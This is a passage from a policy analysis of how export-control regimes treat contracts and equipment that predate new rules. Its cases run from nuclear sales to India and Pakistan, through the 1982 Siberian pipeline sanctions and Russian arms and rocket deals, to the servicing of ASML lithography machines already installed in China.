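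A government can also punish another without any vote, and the United States sometimes did. In September 2001, seven months after it protested over Tarapur, it penalised a Chinese and a Pakistani organisation for trade in missile technology. According to Anthony, neither could receive controlled missile technology from the United States or new US government contracts for two years, and some of the restrictions extended to the Chinese government itself. China did not belong to the missile suppliers' group. American law required these sanctions once officials had made their finding, which left diplomats less discretion. The sanctions also put negotiations at risk, because a Chinese embassy official said that talks on missile exports could not continue until Washington lifted them.

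So the governments that objected to the reactor and fuel sales held back at least partly by choice. The United States needed Russian help with Iran's nuclear programme, and Squassoni warned that quarrels inside the group could damage American aims in Iran and North Korea. By 2006 the United States also wanted Russia's vote for the India waiver, and it would have been awkward to punish Russia for selling fuel that Washington hoped India could soon buy freely. Edward Markey, a member of Congress who opposed the India agreement, similarly argued that the United States could not plausibly tell others to hold back while it prepared to sell.

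China's case involved larger sums, the group was already divided over India, and some members wanted to avoid another fight over a waiver. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, argues more broadly that members' strategic rivalries now influence the group's main decisions in a way they did not during the Cold War. That is a plausible reading of Chashma, although Washington's treatment of India in 2005 looks more like an attempt to win India over than like rivalry.

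### Would penalties have made a difference?

Scholars of international law and politics disagree about whether agreements need penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argue that agreements mostly do not. They hold that governments generally try to keep their commitments, and that when they fail, it is usually because the text is unclear, they lack the means, or change takes time. They recommend that the other parties manage the problem by asking for reports, clarifying the rule, offering help, and pressing the government to justify itself to its peers. They consider sanctions expensive to organise and seldom effective.

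George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that most states comply with most agreements most of the time, but suspect they do so because most agreements require little. They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Each party to a deeper agreement has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the penalty must be large enough to cancel that gain. Both works are mainly about treaties, but their arguments also apply to a voluntary supplier group.

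The safeguards condition required more change from some suppliers than from others. It was already policy in Canada and the United States, so their compliance is little evidence of whether persuasion works. For Russia and China, complying meant refusing willing customers, one of whom was a close ally. They were the two suppliers that claimed the disputed exemptions, as Downs and his co-authors would predict.

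The cases count against the idea that disputes come mainly from unclear rules. The safety exception was vague as written, but members had clarified it six years before Russia relied on it, and the clarification made no difference. On Chashma, it was unclear whether a framework agreement could cover a new reactor, and members twice asked China to explain itself, as Chayes and Chayes recommend. China's second answer was clearer than its first, but it also committed China in front of the other members to the broad reading of the exemption, which may have made it harder for China to back down.

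Penalties alone do not easily explain some of the evidence either. France stopped fuelling Tarapur when it adopted the full-scope condition, although it faced no formal penalty for continuing. Russia reportedly offered India four more reactors at Kudankulam in January 2001, at the height of the argument over Tarapur. Some years later, before the group granted the waiver, Vladimir Putin refused to authorise the export of four further units. He told the Indian prime minister that their old cooperation agreement covered only the two already under construction, and that the rest would have to wait for India's talks with the IAEA and the group, according to World Nuclear News' *New Kudankulam units put on ice*. Russia had stretched the agreement to cover those two reactors but would not stretch it further, although India wanted the additional units and many observers had expected progress that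 day.

Supporters of Chayes and Chayes can fairly count Russia's decision to wait as a success. But Russia may have waited because it had little to lose by then. Washington was campaigning for a waiver for India, so Russia could expect to sell the same reactors a little later with the group's approval, and an early sale might have put the waiver at risk. The 2004 halt in fuel supplies is also weaker evidence for their view if India's stocks would have lasted until 2006 anyway. China had no prospect of a waiver for Pakistan, so holding back would have meant giving up its sales altogether.

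On balance, the argument for penalties fits the reactors in Pakistan better, while persuasion may have affected the timing and number of Russia's sales to India. The evidence is only a handful of exports by two countries, so stronger claims would be unwise. Members were also more united over Tarapur than over Chashma, and China's reactor sales were much larger than Russia's fuel contracts, so it's difficult to say which difference mattered most.

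### Exports that never became public

These cases may make peer pressure look less effective than it is, because they are all sales that the supplier went ahead with. If a protest, or the expectation of one, persuaded a government to drop a sale before anyone announced it, the sale would not appear in the table above.

The objection is reasonable, but the missing sales cannot count as evidence until someone identifies them. Members are supposed to report export denials to each other so that a buyer cannot try one supplier after another. Those notices would show some refusals, but outsiders cannot read them, and they would omit cases in which a company never applied for a licence. More useful evidence might come from the buyer's requests for bids, the supplier's draft contracts, or government papers recording why officials said no.

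A convincing case would need a buyer with money, a supplier able and willing to sell, a retreat that followed a protest or warning, and records that rule out other causes. The most likely other cause is a lack of financing, since India reportedly could not pay for the first Kudankulam reactors when it agreed to buy them in 1988. Putin's refusal comes closest, but only internal Russian papers could show whether he was worried about the group's reaction or was simply waiting for the waiver.

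For China, one would look for reactors that Pakistan requested and Beijing declined after the 2010 and 2011 plenaries. The public record contains at least three more reactors that Beijing agreed to supply. Secrecy could also hide evidence on the other side. Suppliers may have delivered fuel or parts under old agreements without other members knowing, so those members had no chance to protest.

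## How have other export regimes treated contracts signed before the rules?

Governments protested the Russian and Chinese nuclear sales but did not punish the sellers. In two disputes over other goods, the United States penalised foreign companies for carrying out contracts they had already signed. In a third case, it promised not to penalise Russia for old contracts if deliveries ended by a fixed date.

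### The Siberian gas pipeline

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing to build a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. French, West German, Italian and British companies had won most of the orders for the compressors that push gas along the pipe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that all of them relied on General Electric's patents for a crucial component.

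Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped US sales of oil and gas equipment to it from 30 December, including sales under signed contracts. On 8 January 1982 General Electric announced that the US government had refused it a licence to export $175 million of rotors and other parts for the compressor stations.

The Europeans could also get the rotors from the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, which held a General Electric licence to make them. Reagan blocked this on 18 June 1982 by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences. This resembles today's foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

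No supplier group had agreed to these measures. The United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, but in late 1981 France had declined even to refer a sale of pipeline electronics to it, saying the goods were not strategic.

In formal comments that August, the European Community (1982) called the June extension unlawful because it regulated what European companies did in Europe. It also complained that the contracts had been free of US restrictions when signed, and that Washington offered no compensation. It pointed out that exporters could still honour existing contracts under earlier American embargoes, both during the Iranian hostage crisis and when Washington stopped grain shipments to the Soviet Union. A similar exemption in 1982 would have prevented most of the immediate losses, although the two sides would still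 have disagreed about whether the United States could regulate companies operating in Europe.

West Germany had already given itself such an exemption. It had pledged not to undermine the American sanctions, but in January 1982 its economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, told the cabinet that the pledge applied only to new contracts and to those with an American prime contractor. By that reading, the pledge apparently did not cover the German compressor contract, in which General Electric was a subcontractor.

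The companies faced threats from both sides. The Soviet gas minister summoned them to a meeting to warn of harsh penalties if they failed to deliver. AEG-Telefunken, the parent of one German supplier, was already in financial trouble and might go bankrupt without its $265 million contract, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

In July, France ordered its companies to honour their contracts on schedule. Britain's trade secretary gave four companies similar orders in August under the 1980 Protection of Trading Interests Act. Dresser France's parent company in Texas told it to stop work, but the French government used a 1959 requisitioning law to make it complete an order for 21 compressors.

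*Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, describes a freighter leaving Le Havre for the Soviet port of Riga in late August with three of the compressors on board. The US government immediately barred Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, another French supplier, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. A US judge had already refused Dresser's request to block the penalties, so the earlier contract gave the company little protection in court.

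Within days, four senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties. The penalties he then imposed on Italian, British and West German suppliers covered only American oil and gas equipment and technology, and they did not stop deliveries. The British firm John Brown had just shipped its first six turbines, and by early October a German company had sent two of the 47 it owed. An executive at Dresser's American parent had said the pipeline order would not suffer at all, even under the broader ban.

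The administration expected the controls to delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate hearing in July that significant delays were unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union could use its own turbines. Soviet officials reported in September that they had assembled the first turbine of a new, larger model. They had an interest in appearing self-sufficient, but the embargo also gave them a strong reason to become so. The embargo also helped Komatsu, a Japanese competitor of the American company Caterpillar. Japan allowed Komatsu to complete a sale of pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union, while Caterpillar could no longer sell similar ones there.

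Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to stronger measures, including tighter controls on strategic goods, and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. West German and French gas companies had signed theirs months earlier, so the promise did not affect them, although it may have delayed Italy and some smaller buyers that had not yet committed. Reagan had begun with a rule that overrode existing contracts and settled for one that applied only to new ones.

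A reporter asked Reagan that day whether he had caved in to the Europeans, who "gave up pretty much nothing", according to a transcript from the Reagan Library. He denied it. But France announced that it was not a party to the agreement, according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of New York Times reports. The sanctions may have made the other allies more willing to discuss trade with the Soviet Union, but they did not get any allied government to cancel a pipeline contract.

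### Contract sanctity in US law

Many members of Congress disliked the pipeline controls too. In September 1982 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end them, but only if the administration made a certification about Soviet forced labour that it was unlikely to make. Three years later, the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* added a contract-sanctity provision, section 6(m), to the main export control law.

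Section 6(m) covered controls that a President imposed for reasons of foreign policy. He could not use them to stop an export under a contract or agreement that predated his report to Congress announcing the controls. Exports under licences that the government had already issued had the same protection. To override it, the President had to certify that:

- a "breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to the strategic interest of the United States
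- stopping the exports would be instrumental in remedying the situation
- the controls would last only as long as the threat

If he could not certify all this, he could still ask Congress to pass a law authorising the controls.

The cut-off date was the day of the President's report, which had to come before the controls took effect. As with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 cut-off, exporters had no time to sign protected contracts after the announcement. They might still learn of the planned controls earlier, because the Act required officials to consult affected industries first whenever possible. Another clause partly addressed this by extending each control to any transaction made with intent to evade it. But intent is hard to prove when the company would probably have placed the order eventually.

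Section 6(m) would probably have protected the pipeline contracts. Reagan had based the June 1982 rules on the foreign policy section of the law, as the European Community noted, and the provision covered re-exports from other countries as well as exports from the United States. To override it, he might have argued that martial law in Poland was a breach of the peace, but it would have been harder to show that withholding compressors was instrumental in ending it.

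The exemption had large gaps, however. National security controls came under a different section, so a President who could justify a control on those grounds didn't have to exempt existing contracts. The exemption also didn't cover controls already in force. A White House memo held by the Reagan Library pointed out that the restrictions applied only to controls under this Act, and that the President could use other legal powers without them. The National Security Council's staff memo *Criteria* (1987) nevertheless described limiting the President's power over foreign policy controls as one of Congress's main aims.

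The Act gave stronger protection to contracts for farm, forest and fishery exports. When the government restricted these exports because of domestic shortages, the restriction could not affect any existing export contract, and the Act made no exception for threats to peace. The Act also defined "contract to export" to include an agreement to invest in a business that would export goods. Section 6(m) left "contract or agreement" undefined, which leaves room for the same argument about framework agreements that arose over Kudankulam and Chashma.

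The 1985 Act also let exporters ship spare parts for installed equipment without an individual licence, even under national security controls. The parts had to replace the old ones "on a one-for-one basis" in goods that had left the United States lawfully. That wording limits the number of parts, which makes it harder to expand a machine under cover of repairing it, but it doesn't explicitly bar parts that perform better than the ones they replace.

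Congress repealed almost all of the old law in 2018, including section 6(m), and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act, according to the U.S. Code. U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) requires the President to apply controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", including whether an export fulfils a purchase order or other contract requirement. The clause also lists joint ventures and similar arrangements, so its drafters may have been thinking mainly about how companies share technology. It does not mention the date of a contract, but an exporter with an old contract would still find it difficult to claim a right to deliver under this Act.

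The Act lets officials create exceptions to licence requirements when they see a need, so BIS can exempt old contracts or goods in transit but is not required to.

Some contract sanctity provisions remain in the regulations because rules made under the old law stay in force until officials change them (U.S. Code's *Transition provisions*). In the summer of 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 742* still listed contract sanctity dates for items related to chemical and biological weapons. An exporter with a contract from before the relevant date still needs a licence, but its application can be reviewed case by case or under the earlier policy. Similar dates exist for terrorism-related controls, where BIS decides which date applies when it receives the application, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Farm exports had a separate contract sanctity policy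 in U.S. Code's *Contract sanctity and producer embargo protection* (2021).

### Russian arms for Iran

In September 1994 President Boris Yeltsin promised Washington that Russia would stop selling arms to Iran once it had fulfilled its existing contracts (The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Promise on Iran Stirs Trouble at Home*). Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin turned this promise into a written understanding on 30 June 1995.

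Russia agreed to sign no new arms deals with Iran and to complete existing orders by the end of 1999, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States promised not to impose sanctions for those orders and supported Russia's participation in founding the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement, which replaced CoCom, began in 1996 with Russia as a member.

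The governments announced the deal but kept its exact terms secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Stop Selling Arms to Iran* (1995) reports that Chernomyrdin dodged a question about what Russia had to do. The details became widely known only when The New York Times published a story in October 2000.

It is uncertain whether the understanding came with a closed list of contracts. Cole (2000) claims in *Iran*, a short news item on a military affairs website, that the parties never listed the old contracts and that their extent kept growing. But Secretary of State Madeleine Albright later wrote to the Russian foreign minister about "those arms covered by the aide memoire" (the document's official name), which suggests that both governments could tell which arms she meant. Her letter is the better source, but it doesn't prove that a complete list existed. Without one, Russia could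 have added weapons to an old contract and called them part of the original order.

The same letter, quoted by the Acronym Institute, shows that Russia missed the deadline. Albright regretted its "unilateral decision" to keep delivering arms after 31 December 1999. She asked what it had delivered, what it had still to ship, and when, so Washington apparently lacked a full account of deliveries after more than four years. Russia had told the United States during 1999 that it would continue past the deadline, according to the Clinton Library, so the delay was deliberate.

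The understanding collapsed the following year. In February 2000, Cole cited a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow no longer considered the understanding valid. On 3 November, three weeks after the New York Times story, Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov notified Albright that Russia would stop observing the restraints on 1 December (Jamestown Foundation). The publicity may have affected the timing of this notice, but Russia had broken the agreement before the story appeared. The Clinton administration warned that new arms contracts with Iran could lead to sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association.

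American critics argued that the exemption had given away too much. At a U.S. Senate hearing that October, a speaker complained that Gore had secretly promised not to impose sanctions that U.S. law required. The Arms Control Association thought the deals made before 1995 did not appear to be subject to sanctions anyway. If so, Washington gave up little by making the promise, and Moscow had less reason to respect the deadline. Russia's strongest incentive was probably its place in the new supplier group, which it had obtained more than three years before the deliveries were due to end.

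People outside the two governments cannot easily tell how many new sales the understanding prevented while it lasted. Most of the American records in the Clinton Library remain closed. The Arms Control Association judged that Russia had not strictly kept its promise to make no new sales.

### Rocket engines for India

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a supplier group for missiles and the technology to make them. Its guidelines restrict exports that could contribute to a rocket able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In May 1992 the group had 18 members, which did not include Russia.

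In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) two cryogenic engines and the technology to build more (Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*). Such engines burn gases liquefied at very low temperatures and can lift heavy satellites into high orbits. The contract was worth about $350 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

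India said it wanted the engines for launching weather and communications satellites. The United States doubted this, partly because India was in a dangerous confrontation with Pakistan and officials believed India had built nuclear weapons. The Wire Science, an Indian publication, argues that the engines made no sense for missiles because fuelling one and loading it onto a rocket takes days, while an army needs to fire at short notice. That is a good argument about the engines themselves, but the MTCR's limit depends on how much a rocket can carry and how far, so a satellite launcher can exceed it whatever its owner intends.

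Russia's position was unclear. In May 1992 its first deputy prime minister, Gennadi Burbulis, said in New Delhi first that the sale would go ahead and then that neutral international experts should clear it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* (1992). On 11 May the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO. For two years neither could receive exports that needed a US licence or sell its products in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), a copy of the State Department's announcement.

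The State Department said it could waive the sanctions if Glavkosmos and ISRO ended the deal and there was no evidence of other trade that broke the MTCR guidelines. It also said the MTCR's members had concluded that the sale broke the guidelines (Federation of American Scientists). In the pipeline dispute, by contrast, Washington was enforcing a rule that its allies rejected.

Russia kept the contract for another year. By June 1993 a visit by Chernomyrdin to the United States was on hold while the two governments discussed the engines. In July Russian negotiators in Washington agreed to stop the technology transfer. The head of their team, Yuri Koptev, later told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million from space projects, while the Indian contract was worth $350 million (India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish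 volte face* (1993)). He also saw an advantage in keeping a potential competitor out of the satellite-launch market.

Glavkosmos officials argued that Koptev had no authority to cancel the deal and that the Russian parliament first had to ratify the MTCR commitments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. A Glavkosmos spokesman said the company had already transferred about 80% of the technology. An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest. Russia formally suspended the original contract in October 1993, according to ISRO's annual report as cited in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

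Under the new terms, Russia would supply more engines but no longer transfer the technology. FlightGlobal reported that India would get seven engines for flight and two mock-ups for ground tests, compared with two engines and the technology in the original deal. Other sources agree that the technology transfer was dropped but count the engines slightly differently. The Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* lists seven working units and one for ground demonstration, and The Wire Science says that India initially secured four qualified engines. India used the Russian engines on its early heavy rockets while it developed its own.

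The split made sense for the MTCR's members because a country could use each of the seven engines only once but could keep using the knowledge of how to build them. If Glavkosmos's figure was right, though, most of that knowledge had reached India before the negotiators agreed to stop the transfer.

In June 1995, along with the Iran understanding, Russia agreed to restrict sales of ballistic-missile technology worldwide. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agreements gave Russia a prominent role in two international arms-control bodies.

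### Retroactive rule, end date or new contract

| Case | Terms for existing contracts | US sanctions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | New rule applied to them | On French, Italian, British and West German companies; soon narrowed | Companies kept delivering; Reagan lifted the controls |
| Arms for Iran, 1995 | Deliveries could continue until the end of 1999 | None for old contracts | Russia missed the deadline and withdrew in 2000 |
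| Engines for India, 1993 | Russia and India replaced the contract | On the seller and the buyer | Engines delivered; technology transfer cut short |

The retroactive rule did worst, mainly because allied governments, which also had companies and jobs to protect, were willing to use their own laws against it. Heavier penalties might have stopped some shipments, but a long trade fight would have put at risk the cooperation Washington wanted from these governments on other controls. Reagan's advisers seem to have recognised this within days of the first shipment.

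Sanctions look more effective in the engine case, but they were not the only reason Russia gave way. They had been in force for over a year by then, and Koptev attributed the decision to future American business. By his figures, losing that business would have cost Russia $250 million more than the Indian contract was worth, which meets the test that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set for penalties. Being allowed to keep part of the sale also helped persuade Russia. Russia was short of money and seeking better relations with Washington, so a richer or more hostile supplier might have refused the same offer.

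The timing of Russia's rewards probably had a lot to do with its different behavior over Iran. American space business would continue only while relations stayed good, but Russia received Wassenaar membership near the start, and Washington could not easily take it back. A supplier group that offers membership in return for an end date would do better to hold back some benefit until the last delivery. It would also need regular shipment reports from the beginning, so that it didn't have to ask after the deadline what was still undelivered.

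An end date can also lead a buyer to rush deliveries. Iran had four and a half years to collect what it had ordered. Manufacturers can produce AI chips far faster than submarines or tanks, so a chip buyer could take delivery of a very large order in that time. Replacing the contract avoids this if the new terms cap the quantity, as they did for India's engines, but the buyer and supplier must both agree, which usually means offering each of them something.

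## What may suppliers still do for chipmaking machines already installed in China?

Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, may last 30 years if their maker keeps servicing them, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. Permission to service a machine can therefore be worth nearly as much as permission to buy one.

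The dispute over China is mostly about immersion DUV machines, which project deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts ASML's share of worldwide shipments at 90%. These machines are a generation behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch government has kept out of China since 2019.

American companies may not service their tools at Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies may, even if they could no longer sell the same tools there, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. In effect, the Netherlands and Japan grandfather the machines already installed.

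### What a machine needs after delivery

China's most advanced chips depend on multi-patterning, which builds one layer of a circuit through several exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen critical layers need extra exposures on an immersion machine, sometimes four in total. Each exposure must line up with the pattern already on the silicon. ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common model in China, can align them to within 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*.

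Keeping that accuracy takes constant work. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, station full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate tools, swap parts and prevent breakdowns. Engineers have to replace parts that wear out, such as the excimer laser that produces the machine's light. The tools also need software updates. TrendForce doubts, in its market research note *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), that outside repairers could fully replace the makers' precision components, proprietary software and process settings.

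A neglected machine would probably become unable to make AI chips before it stopped working. Slight misalignment does more damage to a layer that needs four exposures than to one that needs a single exposure, so a plant could use a machine whose alignment has drifted to make simpler chips. If the laser fails, however, the machine cannot make chips at all.

Most of ASML's field engineers in China would stay there if the company left. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers locally, often through subcontractors, and ASML sends people from abroad only for certain specialised jobs. A Chinese plant could hire the same engineers at a higher salary, but it would have more trouble getting parts, software and help from the machine's designers.

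### What each government allows

The American limit on servicing dates from October 2022. It applies to "US persons", a legal term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022), a law firm's summary, lists shipping and servicing among the restricted activities, even for foreign goods that are otherwise outside US export rules. The restriction applies when the person knows that the goods will help a plant in China make any of these chips:

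- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below
- NAND memory chips with 128 or more layers
- DRAM memory chips with an 18-nanometre half-pitch or less

This test depends on what the plant makes, so the machine's delivery date is irrelevant. An American toolmaker that delivered a machine to such a plant in 2019 needs a licence to repair it today.

The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, is broader. It also restricts US persons' dealings with listed foreign-made chip tools anywhere in China, "regardless of end use or end user". Some of the limits apply even when the person doesn't know whether a plant makes advanced chips. But an engineer whom ASML hired in Shanghai is usually not a US person, so these limits don't stop that engineer from working on a Dutch machine.

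US-made parts come under a separate rule. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence to send US-controlled goods if the company knows they are going to a restricted end use. The rule has exceptions, but it covers re-exports from other countries and transfers within China, so it can apply to ASML when it ships an American part from a Dutch warehouse, or to a Chinese company that moves the part from an ordinary plant to an advanced one.

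This limit seriously hampers some repairs. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes lasers for its machines, is based in California, though the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes them too. In 2024 ASML claimed that a US ban on servicing its machines in China would not hurt the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. The article noted that nearly all the machines shipped there were for older kinds of chips and were unrestricted at the time.

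The Netherlands controls new machines by model. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for the NXT:2000i and more capable immersion machines, which effectively ended their shipment to China. A year later it extended the requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The government still approves NXT:1980i exports case by case and has not published its criteria for which Chinese plants may receive them, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, an article about an American study in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

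In April 2024, Washington was also urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). That would have ended the exemption for installed machines. In August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines and supply spare parts for them when the licences expired at the end of the year.

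It is unclear whether those licences lapsed. If they did, the effect was limited, because CNAS wrote in December 2025 that ASML "actively services" machines in China. ASML also planned to open a repair centre in Beijing that year, which it said would replace an older one, according to DCD's *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*.

ASML may do basic maintenance but may not install upgrades that materially improve a machine's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The article notes that this limit is hard to enforce, especially when someone other than the manufacturer does the work. The US has tried to control one kind of upgrade directly, with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricting software that could reconfigure immersion machines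 for multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres call this a meaningful speed bump, but add that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to write their own tools.

Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including lithography, etching and deposition tools. TrendForce notes that these rules apply to every destination.

| Activity | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
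| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling a new tool | Licence for listed tools, and for US-controlled goods going to advanced-chip plants | No EUV exports to China; licence for the NXT:1970i and more capable immersion models, with the NXT:1980i decided case by case | Licence for 23 categories of equipment |
| Servicing an installed tool | With exceptions, US persons need a licence at advanced-chip plants, and for listed tools at any plant in China | Allowed, except upgrades that materially improve performance; the best immersion models reportedly needed a licence in 2024 | Allowed |
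| Supplying US-made parts | Licence if the supplier knows they are going to an advanced-chip plant, with exceptions | The US rule also applies | The US rule also applies |

### The Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean memory-chip makers with large plants in China that use American tools, had something close to a US exemption for their installed equipment. In 2022 BIS temporarily authorised them to keep receiving equipment. In 2023 it made the authorisation open-ended by naming their Chinese operations "validated end-users", a status that lets an approved customer receive specified US-controlled goods without a licence for each shipment.

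That standing authorisation ended on 31 December 2025, and annual licences replaced it. When BIS announced the change in August 2025, it said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to operate, but not goods that would expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. No decision on licences for 2027 appears to be public.

The exemption depended on who owned the plants, so it had no cut-off date like those that protect old contracts. One government had granted it and could withdraw it even though the companies had not sold the plants or broken any published condition. A yearly licence lets BIS reconsider the terms regularly. It suits the owner poorly because the machines last for decades, and it gives the owner a reason to stockpile spare parts in case the next licence is late or narrower.

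### The installed base and what ASML earns from it

The most detailed count comes from the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. In its September 2026 study, Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, a former White House and Commerce Department adviser, estimate that Chinese-owned plants imported about 343 ASML immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were newer models and 45 were older ones.

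This figure counts imports and, according to Lianhe Zaobao, does not subtract machines that plants have since retired or re-exported, so it is probably higher than the number now running. It also leaves out foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary of newspaper reporting by the Dutch technology site IO+, puts the number thought to be running at more than 300. Fedasiuk and Torres say only "several hundred".

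Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but cautions that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts. According to CTS, Chinese plants imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. ASML sold 129 and 131 immersion machines worldwide in those years, so about 70% of them would have gone to China. If the yearly figures are right, two thirds of China's NXT:1980i machines arrived after the United States restricted servicing in 2022. An exemption for "installed equipment" would therefore cover many more machines if the cut-off were in 2026 rather than 2022.

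ASML does not seem to publish its service revenue from China. The usual figure, given by IO+, is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, apparently per year. According to TrendForce, ASML's worldwide maintenance and field upgrade business brought in €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of the company's revenue. If that business earned the same amount every quarter, China would account for roughly a tenth of its annual revenue.

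ChinaTalk gives a much higher figure, saying that servicing in China brings allied companies up to 25% of their income. If that means revenue, it can't be right for ASML, because a quarter of its expected 2026 revenue is about €11 billion, roughly what it earns from service worldwide. For Tokyo Electron, TrendForce reports ¥626 billion from parts, maintenance and equipment modifications in the year to March 2026, but this is also a worldwide total.

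New machines are worth far more to ASML than servicing. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's Chinese sales are at risk in total. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. China's share of its system sales fell to 14% in the second quarter and rose to 23% in the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

### How quickly would output fall without service?

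CNAS claims that cutting off regular maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion lithography fleet "in just a year". The estimate relies on one unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, who said that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months, and on the assumption that only ASML can do this work. CNAS provides no model, gives no figure for lost output, and does not define "significantly".

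Other estimates add little. Fedasiuk and Torres also give an interval of about six months, though this may come from the same expert. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the tools would be inoperable within a year, but its own prediction is that Chinese plants "will not screech to a halt". TrendForce predicts slower expansion, higher costs and bigger stocks of spare parts in the short term, and doubts that existing production lines would stop immediately.

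The CNAS estimate is weakest in assuming that only ASML can do the work. Local engineers already do much of it. Chinese plants buy parts on the grey market, a Beijing company called RSLaser could supply some of the lasers, and unauthorised vendors copy other components from leaked designs. Plants could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. None of these sources would match ASML's support, and according to ChinaTalk, losing the lithography machines could end Chinese advanced chipmaking for some years. A gradual decline that varies a lot from plant to plant therefore seems more likely than a general collapse after twelve months. None of these estimates includes data on how often parts fail or how many spares the plants hold, which a proper forecast would need.

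China may also have many more machines than it needs for AI chips. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i, in a plant with enough other equipment, could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in such chips. At the CTS rate, 16 machines would be enough to meet that target even if each chip contained only one die.

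The real requirement is probably higher, because the CTS figure assumes that nothing else limits production, and the same fleet also makes phone processors, memory and ordinary chips. But plants could reserve their best machines for AI chips, so losing half the fleet might hurt China's other chip production for some time before it reduced the supply of AI chips.

### Would ending service slow China down or help it?

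Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the machines already in China could run indefinitely if the Netherlands doesn't restrict servicing, which would undermine every other control on them. CNAS adds that cutting off servicing would force China to choose between repairing old tools and developing new ones, because it has few high-end lithography engineers. Another argument is fairness, since American toolmakers have already given up the servicing business while their foreign competitors still earn from it.

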